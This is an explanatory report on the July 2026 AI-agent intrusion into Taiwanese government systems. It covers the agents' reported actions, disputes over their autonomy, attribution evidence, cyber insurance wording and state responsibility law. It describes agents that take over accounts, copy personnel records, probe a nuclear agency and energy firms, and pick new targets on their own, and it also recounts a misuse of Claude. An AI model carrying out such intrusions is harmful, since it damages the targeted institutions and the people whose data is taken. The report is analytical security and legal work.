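# How governments and cyber insurers reacted to the AI-run attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026

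## The July 2026 attack and the questions it raised

In the first four days of July 2026, a hacking tool built from AI agents broke into Taiwanese government computer systems and copied personnel records. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. The hackers built their agents from OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source frameworks that anyone can download. The Financial Times and Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, made the attack public on 12 August. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) confirmed the next day that overseas hackers using AI agents had attacked government agencies. Nobody has formally said which state, if any, was behind the attack.

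The attack raised two questions for governments: who was responsible, and what they could do while that was uncertain. Cyber insurers worried about whether policies written with human intruders in mind would cover an intrusion run mostly by software, and whether exclusions for state attacks would apply to an operation that no government had attributed to a state. They also worried about who would pay if a similar tool hit hundreds of insured firms in the same week.

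### What the agents did

Almost every figure about the attack comes from Dream. The firm found a 160-megabyte online archive of 1,395 files during general research into hacking groups, according to InternetUA's *Китайські хакери здійснили безпрецедентну кібератаку на Тайвань за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. Dream reconstructed the operation from these files, which were the attackers' working record.

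*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, describes 12 waves of attack from 1 to 4 July. Starting from a single government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 user accounts and copied about 2,564 personnel records. Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026), citing Dream's research, reports that up to eight agents worked at once, each with its own targets or routes. The agents also set up lasting access to one government web application. Blanchard and Satter's Reuters report, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), says the stolen personnel records were from the justice ministry. *「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭*, by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, gives the number of agents as 81, which looks like a mistake for eight.

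There are reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. Dream told Reuters that it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" but declined to share the data, so outsiders have not been able to check its count. Part of the archive is a log that the attacking software kept of its own successes. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the tool treated it as confirmed, which makes inflated totals less likely, but that check was internal to the tool. Dream also works for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The figures may still be right, and MODA's confirmation supports the core of the story, but press reports of its statement include no count of accounts or records to compare with Dream's.

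After the first systems, the agents targeted a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies, some of the government's IT suppliers and a government email system. Reports disagree on how far they got. SETN reported in its headline that the nuclear agency was hacked. Lagonsin wrote that the campaign "moved into" the agency and the energy companies, and Tenable also reported that it reached them. The Financial Times, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented autonomous AI cyber attack*, described the tool as "expanding the attack" to these targets, which could mean that it breached them or only tried to.

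Dream's own blog post is more exact, describing the agents "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses, in the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Reuters also reports that Dream described a scan of the nuclear agency. None of these reports identifies an account taken over or a record copied at the nuclear agency or at an energy company, so "probed" is the safer word. The distinction matters in practice because the energy companies and IT suppliers are the targets most likely to hold commercial cyber insurance, and a scan that finds no way in does not normally cause a loss that a policy would pay for.

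### How the attack became public

Taiwan's government knew about the attack before the press did. MODA says its monitoring unit noticed abnormal attacks on government agencies during July, and that the National Institute of Cyber Security began sending warnings on 20 July. That was 16 days after the operation ended, according to Tenable's dates. MODA did not say when it first noticed the attacks, so the gap between detection and warning is unknown.

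It is also unclear who noticed the attack first. The Financial Times credited Dream, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), while MODA credits its own monitors. Dream says it alerted the affected bodies through national computer emergency response channels, the standard route for such warnings. The news reports give no date for that alert, though one would help settle the question.

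On Wednesday 12 August Dream published its findings about an unnamed government in Asia. The Financial Times ran the story the same day and, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the target as Taiwan. MODA at first declined to discuss the breach on grounds of confidentiality, and TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* still records that refusal. By late morning on 13 August the ministry had confirmed the attack in a press release, which 謝 (2026) summarised for the news site Newtalk in *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防*. The ministry said that investigators had established the attack's source, methods and extent, and that the affected agencies had dealt with the problem. It publicly described the source only as overseas and did not mention China, although Dream's researchers suspected a Chinese link because the operators'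 internal messages were in simplified Chinese.

The July issue of *資通安全網路月報* (2026), the monthly network security bulletin of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is a second official text that has drawn less notice. It briefly reports that hackers used OpenClaw, Hermes and other open-source agents against government websites, that a breach of a cloud service leaked data, and that the hackers also exploited existing flaws in individual sites. The bulletin mentions neither Dream nor the nuclear agency, but the month and the names of the two tools match Dream's account, so it very probably covers the same campaign, perhaps together with similar attacks. According to the bulletin, Taiwanese government bodies reported 145 security incidents that month, 62 of them exercises, and the total was well below that of July 2025.

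### How autonomous the attack was, and whether it was the first

Liu wrote in the CNN report *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that experts believed the attack was the first known fully autonomous one on government agencies. Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, told CNN much the same. The evidence is not strong enough to call the attack either "fully autonomous" or the "first."

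Dream's blog post used the term "near-autonomous". Once the operation was running, the agents decided what to try next, abandoned approaches that failed and shifted effort towards the routes they rated most promising, without a person directing each step. But people had done a good deal of work beforehand. Dream stressed that a system working at this level must be carefully adjusted to its task and the coordination between its agents tuned. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security firm TokenCore, said in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that humans selected the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework, and that the AI then had considerable freedom within that mission. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere". Amir Becker, Dream's chief strategy officer, went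 further than his firm's blog post, telling the Financial Times that he had never before seen an attack on a government run autonomously from start to finish.

MODA used the word "hybrid", but the English versions of its statement differ on what the hackers combined with AI agents. Reuters reports "manual operations", which suggests people at keyboards during the intrusion. The term in Focus Taiwan is "conventional hacking", which could mean only ordinary software with no AI in it. The Chinese reports favour the Reuters reading. 謝 describes hackers' own operations combined with OpenClaw, and SETN uses a word that means work done by hand. MODA did not say in any of these reports how much the hackers did by hand or at what stage.

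The disagreement between Dream and MODA may be real, or they may have been looking at different evidence or different attacks. Dream had the attackers' files, which record what the agents decided. Government investigators presumably worked from the victims' logs, where a request typed by a person can look much like one sent by an agent. MODA may also have been describing a broader run of July attacks, including some in which people did more of the work.

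If Dream has read the files correctly, the attack can fairly be called "autonomous" but not "fully autonomous." Autonomous here means that AI agents choose most steps of an intrusion themselves, while people may still pick the target and build the tool. The human role matters because investigators would need to trace any ties between a state and whoever chose Taiwan as the target, and an insurer would look for the same person if its policy required a human hacker.

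Hackers working with AI agents had stolen government data before the attack on Taiwan. The security company Trend Micro tracks a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the group from initial entry through to movement inside the networks, and the group stole data in some of the intrusions. Trend Micro describes the agent as assisting the hackers, so the Taiwan attack could still be called more autonomous.

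A campaign from September 2025 is a stronger challenge to the claim that the Taiwan attack was a first. Hackers whom the AI company Anthropic described as Chinese state-sponsored used its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. The hackers got into only "a small number" of the targets. If one of those was a government agency, the claim about Taiwan is very weak. The reports by Reuters, CNN and CyberScoop don't give a comparable percentage for the agents' share of the work in Taiwan, so the two attacks can't be compared directly.

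Thailand sometimes appears in the same list, but its case dates from about the same time as Taiwan's. Between 9 and 13 July 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found exposed files from an attack on the Thai finance ministry, which it described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. An agent built on Hermes had largely run that operation too, and the operator had compromised several systems inside the ministry. Two such discoveries within a fortnight suggest that there were other attacks that nobody found. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that Taiwan's was simply the first AI-driven attack on a government that "we've heard about". Lagonsin wrote only that the campaign appears to be "one of the first documented cases" of its kind, which is about as much as the available evidence supports.

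### What a cyber insurance policy contains

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and other computer security failures. A policy is a contract with several parts, and most of the disputes that the Taiwan attack prompted are about how two or three of them interact.

The *insuring agreement* sets out which events and losses the policy covers. In a typical one, the insurer promises to pay when someone gains unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems. This usually covers both the policyholder's own costs and claims by other people. The policyholder's own costs include hiring investigators, restoring data and replacing income lost while systems are down. Claims by other people include those from customers whose data the intruder took.

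*Definitions* fix the meaning of terms in the insuring agreement and the rest of the policy, and they can decide a claim. If a policy covers the acts of a "hacker" and defines a hacker as a person, the definition limits that cover to acts by people.

*Exclusions* remove cover for losses that the insuring agreement would otherwise pay. War is the oldest example, and cyber policies increasingly also exclude some operations carried out by or for a state. In the United States and England, the policyholder generally has to prove that a loss falls within the insuring agreement, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Doubt about whether the event fits the insuring agreement therefore works against the policyholder, while doubt about whether a state ordered it works against the insurer.

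An *endorsement* is a clause added to a standard policy to change it. It may widen or narrow the cover, and insurers often use endorsements to introduce new wording without rewriting the whole policy. Two companies with the same standard policy from the same insurer can therefore have quite different cover.

Three other terms determine how much the insurer pays. The *limit* is the most the insurer will pay, usually over a whole policy year. A *sublimit* is a lower cap on one kind of loss. The *retention* is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a company has a limit of $10 million, a retention of $500,000, and a sublimit of $2 million for losses that begin with an outage at a supplier. If an intrusion into the company's own network costs it $6 million, the insurer pays $5.5 million. If the same loss begins at a supplier, the insurer pays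 only $2 million. In either case, the insurer pays nothing if an exclusion for state-backed attacks applies.

*Reinsurance* is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Policyholders never see the reinsurance contract, but it affects what their own policies cover. An insurer can absorb one client's $5.5 million loss, but it has far more trouble when a shared software flaw causes that loss at several hundred clients at once, so it relies on reinsurers to cover part of the total. If reinsurers refuse to cover a kind of event, the insurer has a strong reason to exclude that event from the policies it sells.

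### The insurance trade press responds

Almost immediately after the Taiwan attack, Sellers argued in *Autonomous AI hit on Taiwan linked to China*, an article in the trade publication Insurance Business, that the attack exposed two gaps in how insurers write American cyber policies. The article appears to predate MODA's confirmation, since it relies on an unnamed person to identify Taiwan as the target.

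One gap concerns attribution. Sellers wrote that exclusions for war and state activity depend on someone being able to say with confidence who was behind an attack, and in this case even the researchers who suspected a Chinese operator stopped short of blaming Beijing. The other gap is that a number of policy forms still define a hacker as a person. Tim Johnson, head of insurance at the law firm Browne Jacobson, had pointed out that this leaves it unclear whether an autonomous AI attacker triggers the cover at all. A court would have to address the definition first, because it would consider a state exclusion only after finding that the insuring agreement, read with its definitions, covered the event.

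The article's argument is clear and useful, but it is weak evidence of how insurers reacted to the Taiwan attack, because much of its expert comment appears to come from other occasions. A lawyer discussing attacks on American water utilities made the point that mixed signals can leave attribution open for months. Kelly Butler of the broker Marsh was speaking on an industry panel about cyber threats in general. Analysts at Conning, an investment and research firm that serves insurers, had argued in general terms that losses from state-driven attacks might exceed what private insurers can carry, and that a government backstop might be needed. Caspar Rogers, a broker at Assured, expects insurers to revisit the kind of wording that the insurer Chubb once introduced to limit its exposure when one software weakness affects many clients. His remark and Johnson's fit the Taiwan case well enough,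 but nothing in the article ties either of them to it.

Christopher Keegan of the broker Brown & Brown gave the article's most direct assessment of the market, describing it as competitive, profitable and not yet repriced for this risk. Sellers quotes no policy wording, so readers cannot tell how many policy forms define a hacker as a person or which insurers use them. The article also counts precedents inconsistently. It calls the Taiwan attack the third publicly disclosed attack in about a year that an AI system ran with little human involvement, but then describes three others that were all disclosed earlier.

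The article does not report an insurance claim. The accounts from Reuters, CNN, Focus Taiwan and CyberScoop do not mention a claim or an insured loss from the attack, or say whether any of the targets had cyber insurance. A large claim is unlikely because the confirmed victims were government bodies, and governments often bear such losses themselves. The reported harm was also limited to stolen data and compromised accounts, with no reports of a ransom demand or service outage, which tend to lead to the largest costs. The energy companies may well have been insured, but the stronger evidence suggests that the agents only scanned them.

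## What the evidence says about who was behind it

Based on the public evidence, whoever ran the July attack probably worked in simplified Chinese and had an interest in Taiwanese government systems. No published evidence identifies the operator or shows that a state ordered the attack.

Technical attribution means working out from forensic evidence who carried out an attack. Investigators collect traces from the victims' systems and, if they can get access, from the attacker's own. They compare those traces with what is known about earlier attacks, then state a conclusion and their confidence in it. In this case, Dream holds a rich set of files but has given other investigators very little to compare with their own records.

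### What investigators collect

Investigators usually judge who was behind an attack from the attacker's servers, accounts and tools, the language of any notes or code, the choice of victims, and habits such as working hours. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used several of these clues in studying a long spying campaign against military systems in Southeast Asia. According to VPNCentral's *China-linked hackers quietly targeted Southeast Asian military systems for years, researchers say*, the team cited working hours that matched China's time zone, cloud services based in China, and traces of simplified Chinese. Taiwan and Singapore share that time zone, so the hours alone would have proved little. Even with all three clues, Unit 42 had only moderate confidence that the hackers operated from China, and it did not publicly assign them to a named group.

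Much of this is missing from the public record on Taiwan. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told TechRadar that Dream's report contains no indicators (traces such as server addresses that other defenders can search for in their own logs) and no hashes (short fingerprints that identify files). Dream also did not say which AI model the agents ran on. Hogue-Spears found an inconsistency as well. Dream's summary says the attackers installed backdoors, but its detailed account says a login requirement blocked the one they tried to use. This affects attribution because spies usually want lasting access, while someone after a single set of records may not need it.

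The attackers' working hours would probably be a poor guide to who they were, even if Dream released them. AI agents can run day and night, so the times in a victim's logs mostly show when the software was active. The times when a person typed instructions would be more useful, and Dream's archive may contain them.

### The language and the targets

Dream noted simplified Chinese in the operators' messages and traditional Chinese in the stolen data. Hogue-Spears pointed out that only the simplified Chinese is evidence about the attacker, though press reports often present both as clues. Taiwanese government files are in traditional Chinese whoever steals them. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* instead describes simplified characters in internal status reports and traditional ones in analysis of the targets. In that account, the attackers'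 own system produced some of the traditional text, perhaps because the agents followed the language of the material they were reading.

OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Simplified Chinese typically points to someone from mainland China. People in Singapore and Malaysia also write it. The script is good evidence of the language the operator worked in, weaker evidence of their location, and almost no evidence of who they worked for.

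AI agents complicate this further, because an agent may have written many of the notes. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) treats simplified Chinese in AI-generated code comments as a clue to the origin of Earth Krahang, a hacking group the company regards as aligned with China. This is reasonable, since people tend to have their tools report in a language they read easily. But the clue is now easier to fake, because a deceiver can tell the agents once to write in Chinese, where before they had to write convincing Chinese themselves throughout an operation.

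Text that a person typed is harder to fake. For instance, "software" is 软件 in mainland China and 軟體 in Taiwan, and a program that only converts the characters of a Taiwanese text to simplified ones would keep the Taiwanese word. Tenable, TechRadar and CyberScoop do not say in their accounts how much of the simplified Chinese a person wrote.

The choice of targets also fits a Chinese operation. Tenable notes that the sequence, from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency and then the energy sector, matches documented Chinese intelligence priorities in Taiwan. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, according to the Reuters story in Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026). That total presumably includes many trivial probes, but Chinese attacks were frequent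 enough to make a Chinese operator the most likely suspect before anyone opened Dream's archive.

The choice of targets is weaker evidence of who was behind the attack than it would be in an ordinary intrusion, because people may not have chosen all of them. Kevin Surace of TokenCore said that humans selected the targets, but Tenable wrote that the agents decided when to expand into new sectors. If the agents reached the nuclear agency by following connections from the first portal, its inclusion would be weak evidence of what the operator wanted. The operator's original instructions would show which targets people chose.

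In other cases, agents' choices have been a poor guide to the person behind them. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a lone operator who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it to be out of scope. Acronis traced the operator to Taiwan, found no clear affiliation and presumed that the motive was money. An analyst who knew only that Taiwan's emergency services were among the targets might well have suspected Beijing.

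### Comparing the attack with known groups

Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, compared the methods and victims of a group it calls UAT-5918, which breaks into Taiwanese organisations, with those of other groups. It found the greatest overlap with four sets of intrusions, including those known as Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, which the US government has linked to China. Talos had high confidence that UAT-5918 was an advanced group seeking long-term access in Taiwan, but that confidence did not extend to the connection with the other groups, which it described only as an overlap.

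A firm can also confirm another firm's finding if that firm publishes enough detail. Trend Micro did this with the hackers who compromised six Mexican government bodies. It matched details in a news report to a group it was already tracking, then confirmed the match using indicators from a later report. Dream's report doesn't give other firms enough detail to do the same.

Open-source agent tools make it harder to match an attack to a group, even when the evidence is public. Finding a tool is stronger evidence against a group the more often that group uses it compared with other hackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group uses a private backdoor in 90 of every 100 intrusions and other hackers use it in 1 of every 100. Finding the backdoor multiplies the odds that this group is responsible by 90. If the group uses Hermes in 30 of every 100 intrusions and other hackers use it in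 20, finding Hermes multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Tenable compared the Taiwan operator with two others that had no known connection to it and found "strikingly similar capability levels", which it put down to the free tools they shared. The agents in the Taiwan attack also took techniques from public databases during the attack, so the choice of technique may reflect what was available online more than the operator's training.

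AI can also make one group look like several. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a spying group that the security firm Bitdefender calls SilkParasite, which built seven families of remote-control malware. Two of the families have the same overall design but are written in different programming languages, and Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI tool the same specification twice. Uren expects this use of AI to make it much harder to group attacks by author. Bitdefender still connected the seven families, and had medium confidence that the group was a "China-nexus actor", a term that could cover a ministry, a contractor or a private gang.

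Some of the code in the Taiwan operation was custom. Dream's blog post, as quoted by CyberScoop, cites the framework's logic for ranking possible routes and correcting its own mistakes. This code is probably the best technical lead in the archive. If Dream shared it, other firms could look for it elsewhere.

### The lone operator in Zhuhai

The most useful comparison is a case that Unit 42 published in July. A Chinese-speaking hacker using the names knaithe and KnYuan ran the Hermes framework with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sent it commands through the messaging app Telegram. In one session in May, the agent searched for vulnerable installations of a program called Langflow, failed to break in, decided that Langflow was a poor target, researched alternatives and moved on to another program. Unit 42 found no human instructions in the session's records after the initial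 task.

Tenable's conclusion that one person working alone had built tools comparable to those used against Taiwan overstates the likeness. The Zhuhai operator's autonomous attacks did not fully compromise any target. The confirmed successes, including data stolen from three organisations, came from attacks the operator ran by hand. The Taiwan agents, by contrast, took over 85 accounts. The cases share a framework and a general way of working, but they do not show that a lone hacker could have carried out the Taiwan attack.

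The framework reveals little about its user. The Zhuhai operator's agents attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, while the operator personally pursued a Malaysian government body for days. Unit 42 placed the operator in Zhuhai based on activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the operator maintained a tool that collected news of software flaws. The AI tools contributed to the identification mainly by exposing the files. Tenable reports that Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the operator was in Zhuhai, but Unit 42's own report states the location without qualification.

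This operator is not unusual, either. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes another Chinese-speaking operator, whose targets included the historical archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties. Hunt.io considered that operator's campaign separate from one it had reported in July because the servers, tools and targets differed. A description such as "Chinese-speaking, uses AI agents, attacks governments in Asia" is therefore no longer much help in identifying an attacker.

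### Tenable's three explanations

Tenable is the only firm in this coverage that ranked competing explanations. It considered a state-sponsored operation, a contractor or other hacker close to the state, and a false flag, meaning an attack designed to make China look guilty. Its leading explanation is a "state-adjacent contractor or patriotic hacker", with state sponsorship a close second that it could not exclude, which leaves the false flag last. Tenable gave no probabilities and did not explain in any detail why it ranked the contractor first. It acknowledged that its assessment relied entirely on Dream and that no other firm had corroborated a link to a Chinese state body.

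Tenable's leading explanation covers both contractors and patriotic hackers. A contractor may break into a ministry because a government client ordered it, while a patriotic hacker may do so without telling anyone. This difference could decide whether the attack legally counts as the state's own act. China does have such contractors. Xcitium's *Inside the Knownsec Leak* (2025) describes a large leak of internal documents from Knownsec, a Chinese security company affiliated with the government. But a contractor acting on government orders would fit Tenable's first two explanations equally well, so their close ranking may partly reflect how Tenable defined them.

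None of the three on the list clearly covers an independent hacker who has no state connection and works for money or out of curiosity. The Acronis case shows that such people run agents on a large scale. In Taiwan's case, no ransom demand has been reported and the attacker was interested in a nuclear regulator, which both count against this explanation, though personnel records can be sold.

Different evidence would support each explanation:

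- **State-sponsored:** servers or private malware already tied to a state group, or intercepted orders from officials. Intelligence agencies are much more likely than companies to have the intercepts.
- **Contractor:** invoices, a client's list of targets, or signs that the operator handed the stolen records to a customer. Similar work for several clients would also help.
- **Patriotic hacker or independent criminal:** a personal account like the one on GitHub, boasts to other hackers, or an attempt to sell the data, with no sign of a client.
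- **False flag:** Taiwanese vocabulary or another language in text that a person typed, or simplified Chinese that appears only where an investigator would be sure to look.

Dream's discovery of the archive online is not much evidence of a false flag by itself, because several other operators have exposed their files by accident.

Tenable sells security products, and its article ends by recommending them. Its main argument is that free tools have put this kind of attack within almost anyone's reach, and that argument is stronger if the attacker was not a state. The ranking may still be right, but Tenable published so little of its reasoning that the ranking is best read as one firm's informed guess. It would be weak evidence for an insurer that had to prove a state was involved.

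### What the agents' own records can reveal

Agents may make attribution easier because they write a great deal down. An agent can leave behind its plans, its failed attempts and its reasons for changing course, while a human intruder may leave a few commands. Agents also make careless mistakes. The Zhuhai operator's agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed access keys, target lists and session logs. Unit 42 concluded that this evidence would not have existed if a person had done the work by hand. Hunt.io found the files from the Thai finance ministry attack in open directories, and Acronis was able to examine the whole system of the operator it studied.

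These records show what happened more clearly than who wanted it. The Zhuhai operator had emptied some folders and turned off response storage in one AI tool. The evidence is also skewed towards operators who leave their files exposed, because a careful intelligence service may leave nothing for researchers to find.

AI companies sometimes have evidence that outside investigators lack. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed that September's Claude campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had built their framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so they were working through accounts on the company's service. A provider can study the instructions sent through such accounts and link the accounts together, and it may also have login and payment details. Outsiders cannot inspect those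 records, so they have to take much of the attribution on trust. Uren later thought the campaign resembled an experiment on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

No company has reported a similar view of the Taiwan attack. OpenClaw and Hermes are frameworks that need a separate model to do the reasoning. Dream has not named that model, so it is unclear whether any provider has records. No provider would have them if the attackers ran the model on their own machines, but if they used a commercial service, its provider may still hold account data that could identify them. In the Zhuhai case, OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the operator.

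### Whether anyone has named a culprit since

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly blamed a state or a named group for the July attack, and no second security firm appears to have identified the operator. MODA's August statement that it had established the attack's source may mean only that it traced the traffic to servers abroad, which attackers can rent almost anywhere. Taiwan's government readily accuses China of hacking in general, as its January figures show, so its silence about China in this case suggests that either its evidence was weak or it preferred to keep its conclusions private.

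The press has often been less careful. TechRadar's summary said China launched the attack, but in the interview below it, Hogue-Spears said the evidence did not establish that a state had directed it. A Taipei Times editorial (2026) described the campaign as "believed to be linked to China" and cited the simplified Chinese. These reports add no independent support because they rely on the same observation by Dream.

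Dream named no state or group in August, but its language had become stronger by October. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) contrasted a new case with a "fully autonomous nation-state attack" and linked that phrase to Dream's August research. The phrase could mean an attack on a state or by one. If Dream meant an attack by a state, it gave no new evidence for that in the October paper.

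Beijing has said little about the July attack. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters in August, and TechRadar reported that the Chinese authorities had not answered requests for comment. In January an office spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, answered Taipei's report on Chinese hacking in 2025 by accusing Taiwan's ruling party of "fabricating rumors" and of directing cyberattacks against the mainland, according to a translation by the Taiwan Security Monitor. Beijing would probably say much the same about July whether or not it was responsible, so investigators could learn very little from a denial.

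## When international law treats an attack as a state's act

Experts told CNN in August that the instigator of the Taiwan attack, "whether public or private", was very probably linked to China, as Liu reported. Under international law, China would be responsible for a hack by its own army, but usually not for one by a private citizen living there.

The law of state responsibility sets out when conduct counts as the act of a state. Its main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Both conditions are in doubt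 for the Taiwan attack. Even clear proof that a Chinese ministry ordered the theft of the personnel records might not establish a breach.

### How an act becomes the state's own

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armed forces, police and intelligence services. Anything an organ does in its official role is the state's act, whether a minister or a junior officer carries it out. Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside government that domestic law has given some "governmental authority", such as a private company with legal powers to guard prisoners.

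A state is generally not responsible for the acts of private people. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Article 11 makes another for conduct that a state "acknowledges and adopts" afterwards. The standard example of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who stormed the embassy were not acting for Iran at first, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held in 1980 that the occupation became Iran's act once its leaders approved it and decided to prolong it.

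### How much control is enough

Most of the argument over Article 8 has been about the word "control." In the 1980s the United States paid and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court ruled in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, even though they depended heavily on American money. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law.

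In the Tadić case of 1999, the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, which required only "overall control" of an armed group, as the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001) explains. A state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just finance and equip it, but did not have to order each operation. The tribunal limited this test to organised groups and still required specific instructions or later approval for a lone individual.

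The Court returned to the question in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Belgrade had given those forces considerable military and financial support and had paid some of their officers' salaries. The Court asked whether the forces were so completely dependent on Belgrade that they were merely its instrument, and found that they were not. It then looked for instructions from Belgrade or effective control "in respect of each operation" and found neither, so it ruled that the killings were not Serbia's act.

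The Court also rejected the overall control test. Cassese (2007) criticised that decision in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He had sat on the Tadić bench, so he was defending his own work, but he had a fair point that the Court had done little to show that its stricter test was based on what states do. The Commission had avoided choosing between the tests and left the degree of control to be judged case by case.

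A government that wanted to accuse China would be wise to assume the stricter test applies, because the Court has applied it twice. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also follows it. A group of experts wrote the manual at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual is not legally binding, but government lawyers use it widely.

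### Three possible authors of the Taiwan attack

If a Chinese military unit or officers of the Ministry of State Security ran the agents, Article 4 would attribute the attack to China. An accuser would have to show who the hackers were and that they were acting officially, but would not need to find the order to attack. An officer who hacked Taiwan only for private profit, without using an official position, would probably be acting as a private person.

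An attack by a hired contractor is harder to attribute to a state. Article 5 would rarely apply, because a contract to do a job for a ministry is different from a grant of public power by law. If officials instructed the company, in a contract or message, to break into Taiwanese government systems, the attack would be China's act under Article 8. A general retainer would not meet the effective control test, but it might meet the overall control test if officials also helped to plan and supervise the company's work.

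Some contractors hack first and look for a buyer later. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company. It alleged that i-Soon carried out some intrusions at the request of China's security ministries, and others on its own initiative before trying to sell the stolen data. If the Taiwan operator acted on its own initiative, the attack was probably not China's act when it happened. If a ministry later bought the personnel records in secret, that would probably not change the answer, because buying stolen data falls short of acknowledging the theft as one's own.

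If a patriotic volunteer carried out the attack, attribution to China would almost certainly fail. General encouragement from officials is not instruction, and wanting to please Beijing does not put a volunteer under its control. That would leave adoption under Article 11, but China usually denies hacking allegations, and a state that denies an attack has plainly not adopted it. In January, responding to a different accusation, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had "always opposed and lawfully combated hacker activities" (Cockayne, 2026).

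### What an accuser has to prove

The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence in the Srebrenica case because genocide is an exceptionally grave charge. It would probably accept somewhat weaker evidence for data theft, but this is a guess, because no international court has ruled on a state's responsibility for a cyberattack.

Outside court, the closest thing to an agreed standard comes from two UN groups of government experts, both of which included China and the United States. The first group's 2015 report said that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, and that showing an attack came from a country's territory or computer networks may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. The second group's 2021 report repeated both points and advised states to consider an incident's wider context as well as the technical evidence. By that standard, MODA's finding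 of an "overseas source" would be far from enough to attribute the attack to China's government, even if the ministry had named China as the source.

*Cyber red flags*, a paper from the European technology policy institute interface, argues that the UN norms often lack the clarity and enforcement needed to prevent irresponsible conduct. "Substantiate" could mean publishing server addresses or briefing a few allies in private. The United States and Britain, among others, deny that international law obliges them to publish their evidence. The Tallinn experts also found no such duty, though they thought publishing evidence was prudent. They expected a state to act on attribution only as a reasonable state would in the same position.

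Public attributions often don't address whether a state is legally responsible for an attack. A government can say, for example, only that hackers "linked to" a country carried it out. An insurance policy can also set its own test of state involvement, so a court might find that an attack was state-backed under the policy even if no state was responsible for it under international law.

### When the software makes the choices

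All these rules attribute the conduct of people and institutions, and an AI agent is neither. It has no legal duties, so the simplest answer is to treat it as a tool whose acts are those of whoever deployed it. On this view, an officer who launches an agent can't blame it for which password it tries, just as a general who launches a missile can't blame the guidance system.

Most recent legal writing accepts this. In *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, Marques (2026) argues that AI creates no legal vacuum, because a state that chooses to deploy an AI system is responsible for the consequences it could reasonably foresee. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 expert workshop on military cyber operations. Some participants argued that AI changes such operations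 in degree but not in kind, while others thought the technology was moving too fast for lawyers to be so confident. The workshop was mainly about the law of war, which has its own rules, so it is only indirect evidence of how the Articles would apply in peacetime.

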